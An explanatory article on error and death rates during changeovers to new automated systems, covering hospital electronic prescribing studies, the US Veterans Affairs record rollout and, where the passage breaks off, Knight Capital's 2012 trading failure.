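# Safety Incidents While Organizations Switch to New Automated Tools

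## What a technology changeover involves and when it is dangerous

A technology changeover replaces an established way of working with a new tool, such as paper forms with software or a manual controller with an automatic one. Organizations usually make the change to reduce errors or costs, and the new tool often does so eventually. But the change takes weeks or months, during which staff are still learning, parts of the old method remain in use, and familiar checks may be gone. An accident in this period can be caused by the new tool, the old method or the gap between them. Investigators need to know which, because fixing one does little to fix the others.

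Hospital prescribing is a good first example because several people handle each prescription and an error can hurt a patient the same day.

### One ward moves from paper to software

In a hypothetical 28-bed ward, doctors write prescriptions on a paper chart at the end of each bed, and nurses sign the chart when they give a dose. The hospital has bought an electronic prescribing system, in which doctors order medicines and nurses record each dose as given or missed. The paper chart is now the *legacy system*, the older system or procedure that the hospital is replacing.

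The hospital first tries the software in *shadow mode*, in which staff enter real prescriptions but nobody treats a patient based on what appears on the screen. *Go-live*, when staff first use a new system for real work, comes at noon on a Monday in March. Only this ward switches then, and others follow in April. This is a *staged rollout*, in which one site, group or task switches at a time. In a 2025 review, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which examines risks to patients in England, calls this an "incremental" launch, as opposed to a "big bang", in which the whole organization switches together.

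By Monday evening the ward is using both paper and software. Insulin stays on paper because the software cannot yet handle doses that change with each blood sugar reading, and patients still arrive from the emergency department with paper notes. This is a *hybrid workflow*, in which staff do part of the work with the old system and part with the new one. It can last for years. *Longitudinal study of the manifestations and mechanisms of technology-related prescribing errors* (Raban, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2024) describes an Australian children's hospital that moved almost all its prescribing to software in 2016 but kept paper for complex opioid infusions and some kinds of insulin order throughout the four years of the study. In *parallel running*, by contrast, staff put the same work through both systems at the same time, so that every prescription exists twice and someone can compare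 the two.

On Thursday the network fails for two hours, and the nurses switch to blank paper charts kept in a folder. The charts are their *fallback*, the way work continues if the new tool fails or the hospital withdraws it. HSSIB found that training did not always cover what to do when a record system failed. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into these failures, *Electronic patient record systems*, with a report due in spring 2027.

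In the third week, a software update starts to hide some evening doses, so the hospital reinstalls the previous version. Returning to an earlier version or system after a failed change is called a *rollback*. Going back to paper would be much harder by then, because the up-to-date list of each patient's medicines exists only in the software. Before March, the hospital could also have set a *stop rule*, a limit that halts the rollout if exceeded, such as twelve serious errors per thousand orders in any week.

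### When the transition window opens and closes

The *transition window* opens at go-live and closes only when the old system can no longer affect the work and error rates have settled. The end of training or the departure of the project team does not close it. On the invented ward, the window stays open for insulin as long as insulin stays on paper, even if every other medicine has been on the software for a year.

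It is harder to tell when error rates have settled. Raban and colleagues counted prescribing errors to which the software had probably contributed and found 1.49 per 100 orders in the first 70 days, 0.87 after one year and 1.11 after four years. The last rate was not statistically distinguishable from the first. Given the study's sample, the rise after the first year could be noise, but if it was real, a hospital that stopped counting at one year would have underestimated its settled rate.

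### Three sources of harm in the same months

A *hybrid-specific failure* is one that would not have happened with either the old or the new system alone. It can occur only while the two are in use together.

Other failures come from defects in the new tool that come to light when people start using it. HSSIB describes a four-year-old girl whose doctors wanted her to have 1,520 units of a blood-thinning drug twice a day. The children's department had recently started using the prescribing software from the adult wards, and the software's quick list still offered adult strengths. The prescriber chose one of these and did not correctly replace the dose that the software had filled in. The girl received 15,000 units five times over three days, which contributed to bleeding around her brain. This was a changeover accident in the sense that moving software built for adults to children created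 the hazard. But it did not involve paper, and the list would have kept offering the same dose until someone changed the settings.

*Steady-state risk* is the risk that remains once the new tool is in settled use. HSSIB's *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration* (2026) gives an example unrelated to learning or overlap. Staff in English hospitals had recorded penicillin allergies as allergies to penicillamine, a different drug whose name appears nearby in an alphabetical menu. Some of those patients then received penicillin-type antibiotics, and at least one died. A hospital pharmacist had reported the problem in 2019, six years before the national alert came out in 2025.

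A defect becomes a steady-state risk if nobody fixes it, as happened with the allergy menu.

Beginners' mistakes are common just after go-live, when everyone is new to the system at once, but they are harder to attribute to the mixture of old and new because they can also happen with the new system alone. Hospitals take on new doctors and temporary nurses every year. *Does the implementation of an electronic prescribing system create unintended medication errors?* (Redwood, Rajakumar and colleagues, 2011) reports a few such mistakes at a hospital where the software was already well established, including junior doctors not knowing how to order a particular infusion.

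### A test for hybrid-specific failures

Based on the definition, we can ask whether any given failure would have happened with the old system alone, and whether it would have happened with the new system alone.

| With the old system alone? | With the new system alone? | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Hybrid-specific failure |
| No | Yes | Defect of the new tool, or a steady-state risk if it persists |
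| Yes | No | Old hazard that the new system would have removed |
| Yes | Yes | Hazard that neither system controls |

In a simple case, a hospital ward switches from paper charts to software at noon. At 8 a.m. that day, a nurse gives a patient a blood thinner and signs the paper chart. After the switch, the software has no record of the morning dose and lists it as overdue, so a second nurse gives it again. This failure is hybrid-specific because it would not have happened with either system alone. The second nurse would have seen the signature on the paper chart, or the software would already have had a record of the morning dose.

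The next case is harder to classify. A woman is moved from the emergency department to a ward at night. An emergency doctor has written her penicillin allergy in the paper notes, but nobody copies it into the software, and a ward doctor prescribes a penicillin on screen. With paper alone, the ward doctor would have had the notes and the chart together and would probably have noticed the allergy. With software alone, the order would have been blocked if the emergency doctor had entered the allergy, but a tired doctor might have left the box empty. Whether a reviewer calls the error hybrid-specific therefore depends on whether they assume the doctor would have filled it in.

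Real investigations face the same difficulty. *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration systems and safe discharge* (2019), by HSSIB's predecessor, HSIB, concerns Ann Midson, a 75-year-old woman with incurable cancer. An emergency doctor wrote her medicines on paper, and nobody entered them in the hospital's prescribing software. A consultant then replaced her blood-thinning injections with tablets. The discharge summary did not mention that the injections had stopped, her pharmacy dispensed a repeat supply the next day, and she took both drugs until a hospice nurse noticed, 15 days after she left the hospital. HSIB concluded that this error, which looks like a typical hybrid failure, could have occurred with or without the electronic system, and that a well-configured system could have prevented it. The hospital had switched on only about 80% of the software's functions, and just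 one division was using the discharge process that would have listed which medicines had stopped.

Anyone applying the test has to specify whether "the new system" means the one the hospital was running or the one it had planned, because the answer can differ between them. The test also finds only failures that could not have happened without the mixture. It misses those that the mixture merely made more likely, which is presumably why HSIB still advised hospitals to minimize the use of paper and electronic systems side by side. Comparing rates over many patients gives better evidence about failures of this second kind.

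Applying only half of the test gives a much looser result. Redwood and colleagues read 485 medication incident reports from five months at a hospital in the English Midlands and judged that 73 (15%) would not have occurred without the electronic system. A few involved duplicate doses after a move from paper to electronic prescribing, but others were wrong choices from drop-down menus, and 36 were missing electronic signatures. The figure therefore mixes hybrid-specific failures with defects and steady-state risks. It also includes only incidents that staff chose to report, and most medication errors go unreported.

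Raban and colleagues' classification has separate categories for the use of hybrid systems, faulty configuration, and workflows that differ from paper. The pharmacists who applied it could use a test copy of the software to enter an order and try to reproduce the error, so their judgments about the new system were based partly on testing. Agreement between reviewers on the mechanism was good (a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement). The most frequent mechanism at every point, even after four years, was the new workflow that the software required. For example, a doctor who means to prescribe medicines for a patient to take home accidentally creates orders for the ward. Slips like this can come from *mode confusion*, an operator's mistaken belief about which setting an automated system is in, and so about what it will do.

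### Measuring the spike and the payback

A *transition spike* is a temporary rise in the rate of errors or accidents during the transition window. To measure one, let r0 be the error rate under the old system, r1 the settled rate under the new one, and r(t) the rate in month t of the window. V(t) is the volume of work in that month. Then:

Excess harm = sum over the window of (r(t) − r0) × V(t)

Monthly saving = (r0 − r1) × V, where V is the normal monthly volume

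Payback time = excess harm ÷ monthly saving

Suppose the invented hospital handles 10,000 orders a month and made 50 errors a month when it used paper orders, so r0 is 5 errors per 1,000 orders. After the new system goes live, the hospital makes 90 errors in the first month, 70 in the second, 50 in the third, and 30 a month after that.

| Month after go-live | Errors | Difference from the old 50 | Running total |
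|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | +40 | 40 |
| 2 | 70 | +20 | 60 |
| 3 | 50 | 0 | 60 |
| 4 | 30 | −20 | 40 |
| 5 | 30 | −20 | 20 |
| 6 | 30 | −20 | 0 |

The excess is 60 errors. Once settled, the new system prevents 20 errors a month, so it offsets the excess in three months. The hospital reaches that point six months after go-live.

The result depends heavily on r1. If the hospital had settled at 45 errors a month instead of 30, the reduction would be 5 a month, and offsetting the same spike would take a year. If it had settled at 50 or more, it would never offset the spike.

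The formula uses rates because work often slows down after go-live. If the ward managed only 8,000 orders in the first month and made 72 errors, the raw count would be just 22 above the old level, but the rate would still be 9 per 1,000 and the true excess 32. A change in how errors are counted can also exaggerate the increase. Software logs late doses to the minute, unlike a paper chart, so r(t) may jump only because the hospital now sees errors it used to miss. A fair comparison needs the same counting method before and after.

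In this sum, a missing signature also counts the same as an overdose. Raban and colleagues avoided this by counting only errors with at least moderate potential for harm, and a hospital could instead weight each error by its severity. Even with weighting, the patients who suffer the extra errors in spring are mostly not the ones who benefit in summer. If the new system soon prevents more errors than it added, that is a reason to go ahead, but it doesn't excuse a spike in errors that the hospital could have made smaller.

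### Why a tool does not take over a task unchanged

The arithmetic treats prescribing as a fixed task that the hospital moves from one tool to another with a different error rate. Human-factors researchers have long argued that this is a poor picture of automation. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She described a designer who considers the human operator unreliable and tries to remove him, but still leaves him every task that nobody could work out how to automate. The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of duties and little support for them. Taking away the easy parts of the job can also make the hard parts harder.

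Skills fade when people do not use them. Experienced operators move a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while beginners make it swing around the target. After years of watching an automatic controller, experienced operators may be beginners again, and they have to take over when something has gone wrong. They also lack the knowledge of the plant's current state that manual operators built up, some of them by arriving 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. Bainbridge cites experiments on attention to argue that nobody can effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. She also calls it "an impossible task" for a person to check a computer's decisions as it makes them if the computer decides faster and takes more into account.

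Bainbridge's point about attention applies only in a limited way to the ward, because prescribing software does not run a process by itself for hours. Her point about skill applies better, because doctors who let the software calculate doses by weight will have to do it by hand when the network fails. Bainbridge also reports a concern that the automated plants of her time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. On the ward, an r1 measured six months after go-live may be too favorable, because everyone working there learned to prescribe on paper. The fallback is also strongest in the first months and gets weaker as staff leave. Bainbridge did not measure accident rates, so her paper gives a reason to look for these later harms but does not show how large they are.

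Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, criticize the lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at" that designers have used since the 1950s to divide work between the two. Such lists rest on the idea of substitution, which assumes that a designer can lift one function out of a person's job and leave the rest unchanged. Dekker and Woods argue that the effects of automation are qualitative, because it transforms the practice and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. An engineer may fairly object that someone still has to decide which tasks the software will do, and that Dekker and Woods's preferred question, how to make people and machines get along together, does not settle this. Their criticism is stronger as a warning against using such lists to predict how automation will change a job.

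Prescribing software gets rid of illegible handwriting, but it also makes room for errors that could hardly occur on paper. In one example from Raban and colleagues, a prescriber selects a ready-made order for an infusion of ondansetron, an anti-sickness drug, and changes it to an oral tablet or liquid, but leaves in the instruction to infuse it over 15 minutes. On the three wards that switched to software in *Effects of Two Commercial Electronic Prescribing Systems on Prescribing Error Rates*, total errors fell by 57% to 66%, but nearly all of the fall was in procedural errors, and on one ward clinical errors rose. A hospital therefore cannot calculate r1 in advance by subtracting the errors that the software will prevent from r0. It also has to count the new errors, and it will discover most of those only after go-live.

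## Error and death rates after hospitals change their record systems

To find out whether errors or deaths spike during a transition, researchers have to count them before and after real changeovers. Most have studied either order entry software, in which doctors type the drug and test orders they used to write by hand, or complete electronic health records. Many measured deaths, which hospitals record reliably both on paper and on screen, so a change of software does not distort the count. But deaths are rare, and most have nothing to do with the record system, so a real effect can be hard to detect.

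### The rise in deaths in Pittsburgh

The Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh installed commercial order entry software throughout the hospital in six days. In *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation*, Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) tested whether the software reduced deaths among children transferred from other hospitals for specialized care, many of whom needed urgent treatment. In the 13 months before the installation, 39 of 1,394 children died (2.80%), compared with 36 of 548 (6.57%) in the five months after it. That is about 21 more deaths than expected at the earlier rate.

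Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that size. A better explanation might be that the later children arrived sicker. Han and colleagues adjusted for other factors that predict death and still found the odds of dying 3.28 times as high after the installation (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55). The raw figures give an odds ratio of only about 2.4, so the adjustment strengthened the association. Part of that increase may have occurred because odds ratios tend to move away from 1 when a model includes strong predictors of the outcome. The differences the hospital measured in *case mix* (the makeup of a group of patients by age, diagnosis and severity) do not explain the rise, but unmeasured differences might.

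Season is a second problem, because children's hospitals see more serious chest infections in winter and only the thirteen months before the installation cover a full year. The fairest comparison would set the five months after the installation against the same five calendar months a year earlier. At the old rate, however, those earlier months would include only about 15 deaths, too few for a reliable baseline.

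The hospital's new way of working could plausibly have raised the death rate by delaying treatment. Doctors needed more time to enter an order than to write one, according to PSNet's *Unexpected increased mortality after implementation* (2011), a summary on the US government's patient safety site. The software had no working order sets, which are ready-made groups of orders for a common condition. A nurse then had to activate each order, and the pharmacy had to review and process it before anyone could give the drug. MDedge, a medical news site, comments that such checks can prevent errors but may not suit intensive care if they are slow. Drugs had also moved from the bedside to the hospital pharmacy, as Carr and First (2014) point out in *Computerized order system linked with increased pediatric mortality*. Digital Health's *Increased mortality after drug entry system installed* (2005) lists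 the time nurses spent at the computer, away from patients, among the researchers' possible reasons for the rise.

These possible causes are unproven, but they fit with a separate study at the same hospital, also mentioned by MDedge, that found fewer adverse drug events after the installation. Software that makes each order more accurate but each dose later could reduce drug errors while harming the few children who need treatment within minutes. A hospital that tracked only medication errors would have judged the installation a success. Han and colleagues advised hospitals to keep monitoring mortality as well.

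The study cannot separate the software's effects from those of everything else that changed around the same time. Critics pointed to the extreme speed of the installation and to other major workflow changes, such as the central pharmacy. PSNet's *Lessons from "unexpected increased mortality after implementation"* (2011) briefly summarizes a 2006 commentary by Sittig and colleagues that drew lessons from Pittsburgh for other hospitals planning the same change.

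It is also unclear whether the rise was a temporary transition spike, because Han and colleagues followed patients for only five months. Doctors get faster with practice, but delays caused by missing order sets would last until someone built them. *CPOE and Patient Safety*, a feature on order entry in the magazine Healthcare Innovation, reports that a doctor named Levin and his colleagues later worked out the causes of the rise at their hospital and reversed it. If so, the higher death rate ended because people fixed the system, and waiting might not have ended it.

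### Children's hospitals that prepared differently

Seattle's children's hospital drew on Pittsburgh's experience when it introduced order entry. Its staff built standardized order sets and found other ways to make order entry faster. They kept a way to get medicines outside the software in an emergency and told doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face. *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues, 2006) examined deaths in the hospital's 20-bed pediatric intensive care unit, adjusting for how ill each child was on admission, and found no change in mortality in the 13 months after installation. According to PSNet's *Computerized provider order entry implementation*, the researchers considered the lessons from the earlier problems essential to that result.

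The Seattle study is good evidence against a rise in deaths as large as Pittsburgh's, but weak evidence against a smaller one. This is because of its *statistical power*, the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. The unit admits about 1,100 children a year, or roughly 1,200 in 13 months. If about 2.8% of them would normally die, as in Pittsburgh, that is about 33 deaths. If the software had doubled the rate, there would have been 33 more, and the researchers would almost certainly have noticed. If it had raised the rate by a quarter, there would have been 8 more, and two periods with identical care would differ by that much about a third of the time.

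In *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates*, seven specialists in order entry software from the United States and Europe compared the two studies and called them "almost non-comparable" because the research designs and installations differed so much. Pittsburgh's figures cover transferred children throughout the hospital, while Seattle's cover a single unit. Seattle's team had also removed several of the delays suspected of causing harm in Pittsburgh. The results might therefore differ because of the preparation, the patients or the method, and with one hospital on each side there is no way to tell which.

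Stanford's children's hospital reported a lower death rate after it began using order entry and electronic nursing records in November 2007. Its staff had first modified the commercial software locally. Longhurst and colleagues compared about 80,000 discharges from the years before the change with 17,000 from the 18 months after. The adjusted death rate fell by 20%, which they estimated meant 36 fewer deaths. The confidence interval ran from 0.8% to 40%, so the true reduction could have been very small or very large.

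The study's weakness is that its "before" period stretches back to 2001, and hospitals change in many ways over seven years. Becker's Hospital Review's *CPOE May Reduce Mortality Rates, Calif. Study Finds* mentions an earlier fall in deaths after the hospital set up rapid response teams in 2005. Lucile Packard Children's Hospital's *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality* (2010), the hospital's own press release, acknowledges that other patient care initiatives may have contributed. Comparing one hospital with its own past cannot separate the software's effect from the effects of other changes made in the same years.

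Healthcare Innovation reports that Stanford did not see even a temporary increase in deaths and credits its preparation, which drew on other children's hospitals with the same core software. But a short spike would be hard to detect there, because the hospital discharged fewer than 1,000 patients a month and about ten died. If the death rate had risen by half in the first month, there would have been five extra deaths, not much more than the ordinary variation from month to month. Those deaths would barely change an average over 18 months.

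### Comparing with hospitals that did not switch

Seasons, national trends and new treatments affect all hospitals, so one way to account for them is to track other hospitals over the same months. Barnett, Mehrotra and Jena (2016) used records from Medicare, the US insurance program that mainly covers people over 65, to study 17 hospitals that each introduced a new electronic record system on a single day in 2011 or 2012. They compared the 90 days before the change with the 90 days after, and used 399 hospitals in the same regions over the same dates as controls.

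In the 17 hospitals, 6.74% of patients died within 30 days before the change and 7.15% after it, as Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, reports. That is a rise of 0.41 percentage points, or 41 additional deaths for every 10,000 patients. Taken alone, it looks like a small transition spike. The method that Barnett and colleagues used, *difference-in-differences*, subtracts the change that the other hospitals went through:

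Estimated effect = (after − before, in hospitals that switched) − (after − before, in hospitals that did not)

Suppose the death rate in the control hospitals rose from 6.50% to 6.80% over the same dates (these two figures are invented), perhaps because of a bad flu season. Since that 0.30-point rise happened without any new software, the estimated effect is 0.41 − 0.30 = 0.11 points. If the control rate had instead fallen by 0.10 points, the estimate would be 0.41 + 0.10 = 0.51 points, larger than the raw rise. The two groups need not have the same death rate, but the method assumes that their rates would have changed by the same amount if nobody had switched. Researchers call this assumption *parallel trends*.

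Barnett and colleagues found no significant effect on deaths, readmissions or safety events when they compared hospitals that changed record systems with control hospitals (all P values were 0.13 or higher). In the 17 hospitals that changed systems, the share of patients readmitted within 30 days fell from 19.9% to 19.0%, a statistically significant drop. In a simple before-and-after study, this would have looked like an effect of the new records, but it was no longer significant after subtracting the change at the control hospitals.

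The method can't account for other changes that occur only in the hospitals that switch. If a hospital postpones planned operations around the switch to give staff time to learn the new system, the remaining patients are sicker on average, and the death rate rises even if care is no worse. If it sends complicated cases elsewhere, the death rate falls, which can hide a real increase in harm. Adjusting for case mix helps with both problems, to the extent that insurance records contain the relevant facts.

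A finding of "no significant effect" also does not rule out a small effect. If the 17 hospitals treated 25,000 Medicare patients in each 90-day period, chance alone would produce a difference in death rates of up to about 0.45 percentage points in either direction 95 times out of 100, even before allowing for differences between hospitals. A true rise of 0.4 points, or about 100 extra deaths among those patients, could therefore go unnoticed. A rise as large as Pittsburgh's, nearly four points, would have shown up, so the study is strong evidence that changeovers of this kind do not usually have such an effect on older patients.

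An average can still hide a large rise in deaths at one hospital. If the 17 hospitals were equal in size and the death rate doubled in just one of them, the average would rise by 0.40 percentage points, almost exactly the raw rise that Barnett and colleagues observed. Nothing suggests that this happened, but a test on the average is a poor way to detect it. The risk of such a rise may matter more than the average to a hospital planning its own changeover.

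The study also covers less than its headline result suggests. According to NEJM Clinician, which summarizes research for doctors, Barnett and colleagues left out hospitals with staggered rollouts because a before-and-after comparison needs a single date. The result therefore does not cover children or the hospitals where old and new systems are likely to have overlapped longest. The study measured deaths, readmissions and a set of safety events found in insurance records, but not prescribing errors. Giving a dose twice or choosing the wrong strength usually leaves no trace in a bill, so prescribing errors could have doubled for three months in all 17 hospitals without much effect on the results.

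### Deaths over several years

Longer-term studies tend to find lower mortality after the change, though several of them provide little evidence about the change itself. Lee, Kuo and Goodwin (2013), in *The effect of electronic medical record adoption on outcomes in US hospitals*, followed 708 hospitals that adopted basic electronic records between 2000 and 2007. The 30-day death rate was 0.182 percent lower after adoption, and patients left the hospital slightly earlier. But the main comparison was between the two years before the adoption year and the two years after it, so it excluded the year when staff were learning the system and would miss most of any spike in deaths.

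Comparisons between hospitals at a single point in time are even weaker evidence. *Electronic Health Records and Quality of Care* (Yanamadala, Morrison and colleagues, 2016) found that patients in hospitals with full electronic records had the lowest rates of death and readmission before any adjustment. Hospitals that can afford a full system probably also differ in staffing, size and patients.

Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein (2018) tried to measure the early and late effects. They compared death rates among patients over 65 in 3,249 US hospitals over five years with the number of electronic functions in each, such as medication lists, computerized prescribing or automatic warnings. Dworetzky (2018), in *Switch to electronic health records tied to fewer hospital deaths*, reports that a hospital's death rate was 0.11 percentage points higher for each function already in full use at the start.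 In each later year, the rate fell by 0.09 points for each of those functions. It also fell by 0.21 points for each function that a hospital added during the study.

On the simplest reading of the first two figures, the disadvantage of 0.11 points shrinks by 0.09 points a year and reaches zero after about 1.2 years. If the decline stays steady, the hospital then needs about as long again to offset the excess deaths from that period. This puts the full offset roughly two and a half years after the start, compared with six months in the invented ward.

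There are good reasons to doubt that the early disadvantage was a "transition hump", as Dworetzky describes it, or an initial learning curve, as A. Jay Holmgren, a Harvard researcher outside the study, called it. The 0.11 points come from hospitals that already had the functions in full use when the study began, and some of them may have finished their changeover years before. The higher death rate at the start could have other causes, for instance that hospitals with sicker patients had bought more software. The third result is more relevant to changeovers because it concerns functions that hospitals added during Lin and colleagues' study, and it shows a decrease with no hump. But a yearly death rate can fall if deaths rise for three months and then drop for nine, so the figures do not rule out a short spike.

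Adler-Milstein told Reuters that the pattern also came mainly from small and non-teaching hospitals. One suggested explanation was that large teaching hospitals had already worked hard to reduce deaths and had less to gain from software.

### Counting errors directly

Most errors do not kill patients, so detecting a spike requires counting the errors themselves. Westbrook and colleagues did this in a randomized trial, *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system on paediatric prescribing errors* (2022), at the Australian children's hospital whose software-related errors Raban and colleagues later traced over four years. They divided the hospital into eight clusters and randomized the order in which the clusters moved from paper to software, a design called a stepped-wedge trial. Every cluster eventually switches, but in any week of the rollout some wards are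 on paper and others are on software. A flu season or a new intake of doctors therefore affects both groups, and because the order was random, the hospital could not choose to start with its best-prepared wards.

In the first 70 days on the software, the overall rate of prescribing errors did not change significantly, but errors that could harm a patient rose 62%. One year after the change, the overall rate was 36% lower than it had been on paper.

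This is the clearest evidence that errors spike when hospitals change record systems, though only the dangerous errors increased. Counting all errors equally would have shown no change at first and then a large improvement, so the hospital would have seen no reason for extra checks in the first weeks. Few of the errors caused harm, so a study of deaths would have missed the increase.

The trial was limited to one hospital and to children, whose doses depend on weight, which makes prescribing for them unusually error-prone. The one-year result is also less secure than the early one, because by then no ward still used paper, so there was only a before-and-after comparison without a control group.

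Westbrook and colleagues had reviewers go through the orders, but most hospitals rely on incident reports that staff choose to submit. During a changeover, managers ask everyone to report problems, support teams walk the wards, and staff who expect trouble notice it more readily. Reports then go up even if errors do not, which is a *reporting surge*. Suppose 100 errors happen on a ward each month and staff report one in ten. If they start reporting one in four after go-live, the monthly total rises from 10 to 25 even though patients are as safe as before. Exhausted staff may instead stop filling in forms, so the total falls in the worst month.

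A hospital can partly correct for changes in how willing staff are to report incidents. Staff are more likely to report serious injuries than minor slips regardless, so a rise in both is more worrying than a rise in minor reports alone. The hospital can also review a random sample of orders each week, starting before the new system goes live, which is better still. It can then use the sample to estimate how often errors happen and the incident reports to find out what is going wrong.

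### The rollout at US Veterans Affairs

Pittsburgh, Seattle, Stanford and the Australian hospital all replaced handwriting with software, but a growing number of hospitals are replacing one electronic record with another. *Transitioning from One Electronic Health Record to Another*, a systematic review of these switches, covers 40 publications, 15 of which concerned clinical outcomes. Most described a single site that had adopted the technology early and had strong research resources, and such hospitals may also be better than average at managing a changeover.

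The largest such switch now under way is at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which treats more than 9 million veterans. Since 2017 it has been replacing VistA, a record system more than 30 years old, with a commercial system from Oracle Health, formerly Cerner. *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization* (Harris, 2026), testimony from September, describes the course of the program. Harris directs information technology reviews at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress.

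| Go-live | Medical centers |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | Spokane, Washington |
| March to June 2022 | Walla Walla, Washington; Columbus, Ohio; Roseburg and White City, Oregon |
| March 2024 | North Chicago, Illinois, jointly with the Defense Department |
| April 2026 | Ann Arbor, Battle Creek, Detroit and Saginaw, Michigan |
| June 2026 | Chillicothe, Cincinnati and Dayton, Ohio; Fort Thomas, Kentucky |
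| August 2026 | Fort Wayne, Indianapolis and Marion, Indiana |
| By November 2026 | Anchorage, Alaska; Cleveland, Ohio |

VA stopped deploying its new record system in April 2023 because veterans and clinicians at the first five sites reported that it was not meeting expectations. During the three-year pause, VA deployed the system only at North Chicago. Of 71 staff whom GAO interviewed in 2023 and 2024, 58 said that the system had increased risks to patients, according to LEGIS1, a site that covers Congress. GAO selected the staff and they were giving opinions, so the figure does not measure an error rate. Their judgment is still hard to dismiss, because most of them had worked with both the old and new systems.

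Other early evidence comes from incident reports. At a hearing in the U.S. Congress, a lawmaker said that nearly 20% of the patient safety reports from the first five centers concerned the pharmacy, and that errors in drug codes could give doctors the wrong medication list for a veteran who moved between a center on the new system and one on VistA. The 20% figure shows where staff noticed problems, but without the number of prescriptions and the corresponding share under VistA, it cannot show whether pharmacy errors became more common.

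VA's rollout went much faster after it resumed in April 2026. GAO's November 18 testimony, *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, reports 13 sites in six months, compared with six in the three and a half years from October 2020 to March 2024. VA plans 26 more for 2027. GAO attributes the speed to standardized processes and workflows. According to Nextgov's *EHR restart was ‘phenomenal’ despite persistent challenges at initial sites* (2026), VA Secretary Doug Collins blames the early trouble partly on the first hospitals being free to set things up their own way.

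Collins told Congress in May, about a month after the Michigan launch, that it had gone "flawlessly", but a month is too short to know. At Spokane, the inspector general's report on clinical orders that the software had sent to an unmonitored queue came out 21 months after launch. Senator Patty Murray of Washington agreed that the newer launches seemed to have gone better, but said that the original sites were still seeing problems. Spokane has used the system for six years, so its remaining problems look more like defects or ongoing risk than a temporary spike caused by the switch.

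VA officials told GAO that the four Michigan centers are generally meeting their performance targets, which the officials take to mean that the centers can serve veterans about as well as before. In August, a VA spokesperson told FedScoop (*VA's EHRM oversight holes must be addressed, House Republican says*) that the system had run for a year without an outage and that the first six sites had met or exceeded their productivity from before the switch. Veterans' groups are also more positive than they were. Orto's *Beyond Go-Live* reports that the Veterans of Foreign Wars, which had criticized the early deployments, now credits VA with preparing staff better and communicating better with patients.

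Productivity figures can show that a center has recovered from the slowdown after go-live, but they do not measure its error rate. EconoTimes' *VA Plans 26 EHR Deployments in 2027 as GAO Flags Scheduling Gaps* (2026) notes that GAO had not assessed whether VA's performance measures were valid or its data reliable, and VA had not finished a survey of users. The targets GAO mentions concern four of the 13 centers.

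The order in which hospitals switch may also affect the results. Collins says more centers want to move up the list than VA can accommodate. If VA lets the eager ones go early, they will tend to have committed managers and well-trained staff, and their results will be better than those of the hospitals that follow. The 2026 sites also received software that VA and Oracle had been repairing for three years. Better results than at Spokane in 2020 are therefore to be expected, but they do not show how much of the improvement is due to the repairs, the standardized workflows or the choice of sites.

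VA's schedule allows a comparison that few health systems can make. VA plans to switch all 170 medical centers by November 2031, and until then researchers could compare the change at each newly switched center with the change over the same months at centers still using VistA, as Barnett and colleagues did with outside hospitals. If VA randomized the sequence of switches within each year, the study would come close to the Australian trial on a far larger scale. Reviewers would have to check samples of orders in the same way under both systems, starting some months before each switch. Detecting a modest rise in deaths alone would require data from many centers.

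GAO's warnings concern management more than patient outcomes. According to The Spokesman-Review, Spokane's newspaper, Harris told a House subcommittee in December 2025 that VA did not plan a comprehensive independent assessment of the system before the Michigan launch, and that this added to the risk for patients. At that time, VA had not fully carried out 16 of GAO's 18 recommendations. By November 2026, 11 remained, and GAO was still asking for a complete schedule of the work.

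Graham (2026), in *VA physicians' and dentists' association urges pause*, reports that the association asked VA to halt new deployments of the record system until there have been independent safety reviews and repairs at the centers that already use it. The association's members are likely to hear more from colleagues who have problems with the system than from those who don't, so the request is not itself evidence that harm has increased. But an independent review would measure harm, which VA's productivity figures leave out.

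A halt would also prolong the period in which veterans move between centers on different systems, which causes some of the errors in the shared medication data. Whether a halt is worthwhile depends on the error rates at the 13 new sites, which VA has not published. The next four centers, in Wisconsin and Michigan, are due to go live in January 2027.

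## Failures that occur only while old and new systems run together

Comparing error counts before and after a changeover can show that harm rose, but not whether running the old and new systems together caused the rise. Accident investigators trace a single failure back to its causes, so they can often tell whether it needed both systems. Their cases are poor evidence of how common such failures are, because investigators rarely study combined systems that did no damage. But the cases are detailed enough for us to apply the test for hybrid-specific failures to each one. Most involve one of two mechanisms. Either part of the old system can still act after everyone has stopped thinking about it, or the old and new systems hold conflicting records of the same thing.

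### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On August 1, 2012, it lost more than $460 million on trades it made in 45 minutes. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US markets. Knight consented to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

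The trades came from an automatic order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. It ran on eight servers. Knight was changing it because the New York Stock Exchange was about to open a new program for small investors' orders.

The problem dated from 2003, nine years earlier, when Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left the code on the servers, where an order could still start it. Power Peg relied on a counter that added up the shares traded for each customer and stopped the smaller orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not test Power Peg again. From then on, Power Peg would have sent orders without stopping, but nobody noticed because nobody used it.

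In 2012 the developers needed a way to mark orders for the exchange's new program, so they reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. They meant to delete the Power Peg code in the same update, so that "yes" would start the new function instead. Reusing the flag was safe only if every server received the update.

Knight's technicians installed the new code on a few servers at a time, starting on July 27. One technician did not copy it to the eighth server. Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check, and nobody realized that server still had the old code. The staged installation did not reveal the mistake, presumably because the exchange's program did not open until August 1 and no flagged orders arrived before then.

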